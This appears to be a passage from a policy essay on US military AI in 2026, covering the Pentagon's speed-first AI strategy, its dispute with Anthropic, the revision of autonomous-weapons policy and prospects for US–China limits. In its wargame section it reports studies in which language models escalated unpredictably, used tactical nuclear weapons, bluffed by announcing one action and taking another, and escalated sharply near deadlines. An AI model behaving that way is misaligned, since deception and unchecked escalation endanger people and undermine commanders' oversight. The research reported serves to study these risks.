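In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Forty-eight salaries account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving presumably comes from cutting contractors and other test support. The services can still test their own weapons, but fewer outsiders check their work, and a service that has promised Congress a new weapon has an interest in seeing it pass.

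In a six-page strategy memo signed by Hegseth on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told the armed forces to become "AI-first". The best-known line ranks the risk of slowness above the risk of "imperfect alignment", but the instructions further down may matter more:

- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- AI suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon is to treat this as a primary criterion when it buys.
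- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a review of their funding.

The memo also says that the department must eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that covers testing, evaluation and certification. The sentence is badly written and could be read as a promise to remove obstacles to testing. But it ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees testing as one of the obstacles.

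Some of these obstacles should be removed. When one office has already approved software as secure, a second office often repeats the whole process before using it, and the memo's plan to have offices accept each other's approvals probably reduces safety only slightly. The 30-day rule is more worrying. A new language model can behave differently from the old one in unexpected ways, so testers have to start again with each release. The memo sets the same deadline for all models, and while a month may be enough to test one that summarises emails, it is very little time to test one that helps choose targets.

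The instruction to weigh risks as if at war also makes delay seem more harmful. In the drone-defence example, it counts 30 lives as a reason for haste even in peacetime. The United States was at war with Iran seven weeks later, which is a point in Hegseth's favour. But his instruction covered the whole department, including weapons that would be of no use against Iran.

Besides monthly reports on speed, the memo calls for measures of how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. It doesn't call for error rates, though the office designing the measures could add them. The memo never names China. It refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", and says the United States must build on the lead it already has. Shanahan's scenario was about being left behind, but by 2026 the Pentagon was calling for more speed even though it believed it was ahead.

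### Where Directive 3000.09 stands

Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive parts of it. Nothing public shows that it has. The larger threat to the directive is a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

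A week later, before any new text was available, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how he would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No replacement appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest known policy.

Revising the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons need not weaken it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights, and that the update is a chance to tighten the definitions. An annual review would also be sensible because the technology changes so fast, if the review can add requirements as well as remove them.

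Congress may limit the Pentagon's freedom through rules in the annual defence bill, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on in July. The rules would write human judgment and some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill does not define human judgment, so it would be as vague as the directive on that point, but the Barrier Removal Board could not waive the requirements once they were law.

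### The dispute with Anthropic

While officials were rewriting their own rules, they were also in a dispute with Anthropic over its limits on the use of its AI model, Claude. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

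In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The January strategy then made "any lawful use" a standard term for every AI contract.

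Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

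Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would cover work unrelated to the military, such as a company that sells boots to the Army using Claude to write its advertisements.

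Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and officials soon ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. But on 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
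|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A procurement statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries, and the Constitution | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the Constitution |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
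| Effect | Struck down the contractor ban and the label under this statute | Left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

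The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon much more deference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description is accurate, but it applies equally to the models replacing Claude.

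Neither case is over. Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, reported that the government planned to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. A bipartisan group of former officials backed the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Going into December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain but had lost its attempt to impose a general boycott.

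### Was the dispute about China?

China hardly appears in the government's case. In his four-page memo justifying the label, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company could do this. Michael also complained about Anthropic's terms, its dealings with the press and a question one of its executives had reportedly asked about a military operation. Trump and Hegseth wrote about who commands the armed forces. When the appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, it cited an "active military conflict", referring to the war with Iran.

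Michael did bring up China outside court. During the negotiations he told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and in his Senate testimony he used the interception of a Chinese missile to argue for updating Directive 3000.09. He may sincerely believe that a supplier's limits would leave the country vulnerable to China. But a Pentagon mainly worried about falling behind would hardly have dropped a model whose capabilities Hegseth had just called exquisite and spent six months replacing it. It accepted that delay to establish that suppliers could not set conditions.

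There is a reasonable case for its position. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. An officer in battle should not have to wonder whether a contract allows the next order. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them for an exception, which would be a bad way to run a war. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify forbidding a boot manufacturer to use Claude.

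The Pentagon said during its dispute with Anthropic that it did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, so the dispute does not show that it was about to build one. Losing the contractual limit still matters because the Pentagon's own policies are now the main safeguard beyond the law, and the president has ordered the most important of them rewritten for speed. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic also worries that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That risk may make contractors slower to report faults in their own products.

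### Have the looser rules caused harm?

The Pentagon has loosened its oversight of AI. Hegseth cut the test office by half and put his demands for speed in writing. The effects are much less clear. The Pentagon has not publicly listed the requirements its board has waived or the tests programmes have shortened, and no public evidence connects a particular death to these changes. Even the strike on a school in Minab, the best-known mistake of the Iran war, may have resulted from an outdated database entry.

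The absence of known harm so far offers limited reassurance, partly because a weapon whose testers skipped a step in 2026 may not see combat for years. The Pentagon has also cut staff at its test office, which was one of the main sources of public information about faulty weapons. Those cuts make failures more likely and harder to find.

Serving commanders have tended to be more careful in public than the January strategy. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI should improve commanders' decisions but must never make them. In March 2026 Adm. Brad Cooper, who was running the war against Iran, praised AI for cutting work from hours to seconds and said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. That promise does not show how long each person spends on a target, and the speed he praised leaves less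 time for checking.

### How automated systems could escalate a crisis

The simplest accidents involve a faulty weapon, but two automated systems can also cause trouble by responding to each other, even when both work as intended.

In April 2011 the price of a biology textbook about flies reached $23.7 million on Amazon. Two sellers were using software to set their prices, and neither noticed the problem until the price was in the millions. One program charged 0.9983 times the competitor's price, to undercut it slightly. The other charged about 1.27 times the competitor's price, perhaps because its owner didn't have the book and planned to buy it from the first seller if anyone ordered it. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent.

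Suppose that two fleets of drones face each other in the Taiwan Strait. One side's software sends slightly fewer drones than it detects opposite, and the other's sends 27 per cent more than it detects, as a safety margin. After 30 rounds, each would be ordering more than 1,200 times as many drones as it started with. If officers made one decision a day, this would take a month, and someone would phone the other side. Software making a decision every two seconds would reach the same point in a minute. Both sides would run out of drones long before then, but the shooting might already have started.

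If the product of the two multipliers had been less than 1, the confrontation would have died down on its own. Neither side can be sure of this in advance because the other side's rule is secret, but testing can show whether a system avoids escalating against many possible opponents.

The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators reported that an investment fund had used a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and resold them to one another, at one point trading 27,000 in 14 seconds. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, creating feedback between the programs. Economists still argue about how much of the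 crash the fund's program caused.

The crash ended after the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A battlefield has no neutral operator who can pause both sides, and losses such as a sunk ship can't be undone. In these respects, the analogy understates how hard military escalation is to stop.

In other ways, the comparison with the flash crash exaggerates the danger. A share can change hands thousands of times a second, but missiles take time to reach their targets and drones have to recharge. Most militaries also leave the decision to start a war to political leaders, who could treat a clash between uncrewed machines as an accident. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, partly because it would have killed people and nobody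 had been aboard the drone. Cyber operations are probably closest to the flash crash, since both attack and response happen at the speed of software.

Armies can build some pauses into their own weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator. This is one of the directive's most useful provisions and one of the worst to remove, because it protects Americans even if China adopts nothing similar.

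### Language models in wargames

Language models are less predictable than simple rules that one knows, and the January strategy calls for AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Researchers have therefore tested models by putting them in charge of imaginary countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a simulated country. Each turn, the copies chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and their escalation was hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. The model most likely to launch them was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training, which no sensible military would use for this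 purpose.

That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but differed significantly on others. Telling a model that its simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the players' choices, which is a serious defect in software meant to predict how a particular enemy will behave.

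Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more demanding game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced a planned action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. The models bluffed and tried to detect their opponents' bluffs. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

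The result about deadlines bears most directly on the argument for speed, because it suggests that a model tested under relaxed conditions may behave very differently in a crisis. But 21 games is a small sample, and a model may make choices in a game that it would not make in a real crisis. Human players use nuclear weapons in wargames far more often than governments have in reality. The models Payne tested are also much less advanced than those of December 2026, which may be more cautious or better at winning. The experiments are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about nuclear weapons, which Washington and Beijing have both said humans should control. They are less relevant to a model that suggests refuelling routes and leaves the choice to an officer.

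### Is there similar pressure in China?

PLA writers have described the pressure for speed more openly than most American officials. Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* takes its title from a Chinese idea about the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to follow. Armies that reach that point would have to leave many decisions to machines. The PLA also gives AI suppliers short deadlines that leave little time for testing, although many of those orders seem to be for experiments.

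The PLA's doubts about unreliable software and the Party's wish for control give China reasons not to sacrifice testing and human control for speed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the PLA has cut its testing, because China has published neither a detailed policy comparable to Directive 3000.09 nor reports from its weapons testers. The Pentagon's changes are easier to criticise partly because it publishes much more.

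This secrecy makes it easy for each side to use the other as an excuse for skipping tests. An American official can say that the PLA skips them, and nobody without access to classified intelligence can prove otherwise. A Chinese official can cite Hegseth's memo to justify doing the same.

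## Can the United States and China agree on limits to military AI?

The United States and China have already agreed on one limit. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted that this was the first such agreement between the two countries, and that China had reportedly resisted nuclear talks for months. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, so the Lima statement changed China's public position more than America's.

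The statement is a political promise that a later leader on either side could drop without breaking any law, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It also doesn't cover the software that detects an incoming attack or proposes a response, although a president with ten minutes to decide would depend on both. A government could keep the promise and still launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

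### Declarations that fewer great powers sign

The broadest American text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments say they will test systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and make sure operators can switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped that passage before publishing the final text in November 2023.

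Most of this resembles what the Pentagon already required of itself, so the United States gave up little by signing. China had little reason to join a text its rival had written.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. None of the outcomes is binding:

| Summit | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
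| The Hague, February 2023 | A general "call to action" | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A more detailed "Blueprint for Action" | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles, signed by 35 of 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |

China stopped signing the summit texts when they became more detailed, and the United States stopped after a change of president. The summits may still be useful to the countries that attend, but they no longer commit either the US or the Chinese military.

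### Official talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. No second round seems to have followed in 2025, but Trump confirmed that AI guardrails were on the agenda when he visited Beijing in May 2026. The Next Web called this "a procedural signal" more than a substantive announcement. The two governments also planned a new trade board, but the Council on Foreign Relations said it appeared to leave out AI and military technology. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the meeting with making the two countries' dealings on AI more pragmatic.

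The two countries reached a more definite agreement during Xi's visit to Washington in September, when they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The matching texts at least show that both governments think they agreed to the same thing.

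The United States and China had agreed to little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The direct alert channel is supposed to carry warnings about serious incidents involving each country's models, and the governments also plan to compare how they test advanced models, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026). But by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to a second EconoTimes article, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). It is also unclear whether a malfunctioning military drone would count as an incident. Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but public reports do not make clear whether it took place.

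Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, as "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

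The first version would apply to a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, a weapon both navies would surely refuse to give up. Under the second, a president who ordered an invasion would have satisfied the rule for every drone that followed, even if the drones chose all their own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until the two governments publish a text, the narrower version is the safer guess, because it would require hardly any change from either military.

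On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. It gave no time frame and contained no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's or the United States'. It may likewise resist limits on military AI wherever it thinks it is behind.

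### The UN decision of 21 November

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for about 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which drew on a report in the Guardian.

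After an all-night session, the conference instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" a possible instrument by 2028. Diplomats chose "elaborate" because "negotiate" would have implied a treaty, and they left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

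Russia did the most to prevent formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American opposition as well. ABC News reported that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop these weapons. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against one in 2025.

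China joined the consensus, which required every party's agreement. Any one country can therefore indefinitely block a treaty that most governments want. Those governments could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. But the United States, China and Russia all stayed out of the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

### What China says it would ban

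In April 2018 China told the UN talks that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not have covered development or production, so the PLA could have gone on designing, building and storing the weapons. The offer therefore does not show that China is more willing than the United States to accept limits, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

China's definition narrowed the offer further. In a paper that month it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

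- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions or targets.
- They learn on their own, in ways that exceed human expectations.

In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which meet this definition, and regulating "acceptable" ones, which humans could suspend at any time. The ban would not cover a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but has an off switch. It would also exclude nearly everything else an army might want to buy, because commanders want to be able to stop their weapons. Decision-support systems would not be banned either, because a person formally approves the target.

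This may be propaganda meant to embarrass Washington without requiring China to give anything up. It may also be an opening offer from a government that is willing to negotiate but won't give up useful weapons first. China's general appeals for arms control, like the one China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported in October, don't show which is true. A better test would be whether China would ban a weapon that it wants and could build.

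The Pentagon's definition is much broader and would include the tank-hunting drone with an off switch. The two governments could therefore sign the same statement on "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about which weapons it covers.

### Unofficial talks

Meetings between experts who don't represent their governments, which diplomats call track 2 talks, can help with such misunderstandings. Retired officers and scholars can admit that a term is unclear, or try out a proposal, without committing anyone to it. Shanahan's meetings with Chinese experts were track 2 talks, according to CNAS.

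Participants usually agree not to quote one another, so little is public about any particular meeting, and it is hard to credit the talks with a specific result. Shanahan argued to senators in 2023 that talks can reduce mutual suspicion, which is valuable but almost impossible to measure. One of the better-documented series, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in 2019 and has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary is modest but useful, because an agreement on "human control" will be worthless if the phrase means different things in English and Chinese.

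Unofficial talks can also take a long time to influence policy. In the 1960s American scientists used meetings with Soviet colleagues to argue that missile defences would make the other side build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found it absurd to object to defence. But in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and historians still debate how much the scientists influenced them.

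### Why inspecting software is so difficult

Suppose the two countries agreed that no drone may attack without a person's approval, and an American inspector visited a Chinese air base to check.

An inspector examining a drone would learn almost nothing about whether it needs human approval to attack. A drone that proposes a target and waits for approval needs the same camera, processor, radio and explosive as one that attacks at once, and the difference may be a single setting. The PLA would also have a plausible reason to include an automatic mode, since an enemy might jam the radio link.

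The inspector would therefore have to examine the software, and the PLA would have good reason to refuse. The code might show which vehicles the drone recognises, how it tells a real launcher from a decoy and what it does when it loses contact. An American who knew all that could design better decoys. The Pentagon would refuse a Chinese inspector for the same reason.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A program can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the PLA gave inspectors the fingerprint of its approved software, the inspectors could later check that a drone still carried the same file without reading it. But the fingerprint does not show what the software does. Somebody both sides trust would have to examine the software at least once, and even full access might not reveal how a large neural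 network would behave in battle.

The PLA could also install different software as soon as the inspector had left, which would defeat the usual method of checking a large arsenal by random sample. If one missile in twenty is illegal, inspectors who examine 60 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That result stays useful for a while because replacing the other missiles would take years, whereas every drone could pass inspection and break the rule the next day.

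The chips described earlier, which would let a state prove how it had configured a weapon, might one day solve this. Alternatively, each drone could keep a sealed record of who approved every attack, and its owner could open the record after a disputed incident. Either method would work only for drones that carried the equipment, and a country could keep drones without it in a warehouse.

*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about verification, but only for projects to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification has succeeded when the forbidden activity is easy to distinguish from civilian work and is not integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Military AI in general meets neither, because image recognition, navigation and planning software are used throughout the civilian economy. *Superintelligence and the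 Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

### Limits that do not depend on reading code

The limits most likely to work are those that a country can check from outside or would want to keep anyway.

Human control over nuclear launch belongs to the second group. No Chinese inspector will see the software in American nuclear command systems, so nobody can verify the Lima promise in the ordinary sense. But neither president has much reason to cheat, because neither gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The main exception would be a government that feared losing its leaders and missiles in a surprise attack. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. Better protected missiles and communications would probably do more to preserve human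 control than a stricter promise.

The two governments could next extend the promise to early warning by each pledging never to treat an AI system's warning as sufficient evidence of an attack. This pledge would be just as hard to verify, but it would address the more likely accident.

Either side can easily check an incident channel by calling it to see whether anyone answers. The other side may not answer, however. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel for AI incidents would need regular drills and a duty officer with permission to speak. The two sides should also agree in advance on what a useful message contains, such as "that boat is ours, it has malfunctioned, and we have not ordered it to approach you".

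Rules for uncrewed craft are probably the best opportunity for a new agreement. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while a US ship was trying to recover it. China returned the drone five days later. Nobody was hurt, but there will be far more drones in the South China Sea in the 2030s, and some will be armed.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing one another, and the United States and China agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Washington and Beijing could add rules for drones, for example that uncrewed boats must stay at least 500 metres from crewed warships, or that neither side may seize a marked drone. Radar and video would show whether a boat had come too close. The distance rule would apply whether a person or a program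 was steering, so no one would have to inspect the code.

General limits on AI in targeting have none of these advantages. A missile looks the same in flight whether an analyst or a program found its target. An outsider cannot tell whether an officer who approved a strike studied the evidence for ten minutes or clicked a button after two seconds. Both militaries also consider AI targeting extremely useful. They could still promise to use it "responsibly", but neither could rely on the other to keep that promise.

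### What missiles and submarines suggest

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how well verification can work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them, with inspectors from the other side watching.

The treaty worked despite a problem like the one with software. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made a legal one, the SS-25, with a similar first stage. American inspectors stayed outside the factory gate for years and X-rayed part of what came out. They could tell the missiles apart without learning everything about them. This worked because missiles are large, leave a factory through a gate and take a long time to replace. Both countries also had plenty of other nuclear weapons, so obeying the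 treaty did not leave either defenceless.

The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many such missiles as it liked.

The attempt to regulate submarines between the world wars failed. In a 1936 protocol, the major naval powers confirmed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. But a submarine that surfaces to do this gives up its main advantage and may be shot at. Germany accepted the protocol that year but was ignoring it soon after the Second World War began. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

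The rule failed because it made submarines nearly useless in the war their owners were fighting. Lack of verification was not the cause, since everyone could see that submarines were sinking ships without warning. A requirement that a person approve every shot could fail for the same reason if jamming regularly cut the link between drones and their operators. A rule that lets an operator choose the target before the drone loses contact has a better chance, since armies in Ukraine already fight this way.

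### Should the United States act alone?

Some precautions, such as realistic testing and keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, are worth taking even if China does nothing, because they protect Americans from faults in their own software. Rendall and his co-authors favour unilateral safety work as well as cooperation, although they are mainly concerned about superintelligence.

The United States can also give safety methods away. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevented unauthorised use. In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy the idea, since more secure Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too. The Pentagon might publish ways to test whether two automated systems would escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. A Chinese system that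 passed such a test would be less likely to start a war by accident.

The argument against acting alone is strongest for precautions that take effect during a fight. Suppose 100 attack drones approach an American base within two minutes, and one operator needs five seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve 24 shots, so even if every shot hits, 76 drones get through. An enemy whose defences fire automatically does not have this delay. Once the enemy knows that an operator must approve each American shot, it will also send more drones at once or jam the operator's link. Such restraint could help the less careful side win and might make it more willing to attack.

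Five operators could handle those 100 drones, so human approval may sometimes cost only a few extra salaries. Against 1,000 drones, the base would need 42 operators, each with five seconds per decision, which is hardly enough time to exercise judgment. It then makes more sense for an officer to switch on an automatic defence for a limited time and area, as officers on ships already do.

Secret restraint also reassures nobody. If the Pentagon quietly spends an extra year testing a drone swarm, Chinese planners will see the swarm but not the extra testing. To influence China, the United States would have to publish its testing rules and perhaps some of the results, and accept that the PLA would learn something about its weapons. That is probably a good trade for a weapon that might start a war by accident, but probably not for a missile defence, because the PLA would learn where to aim.
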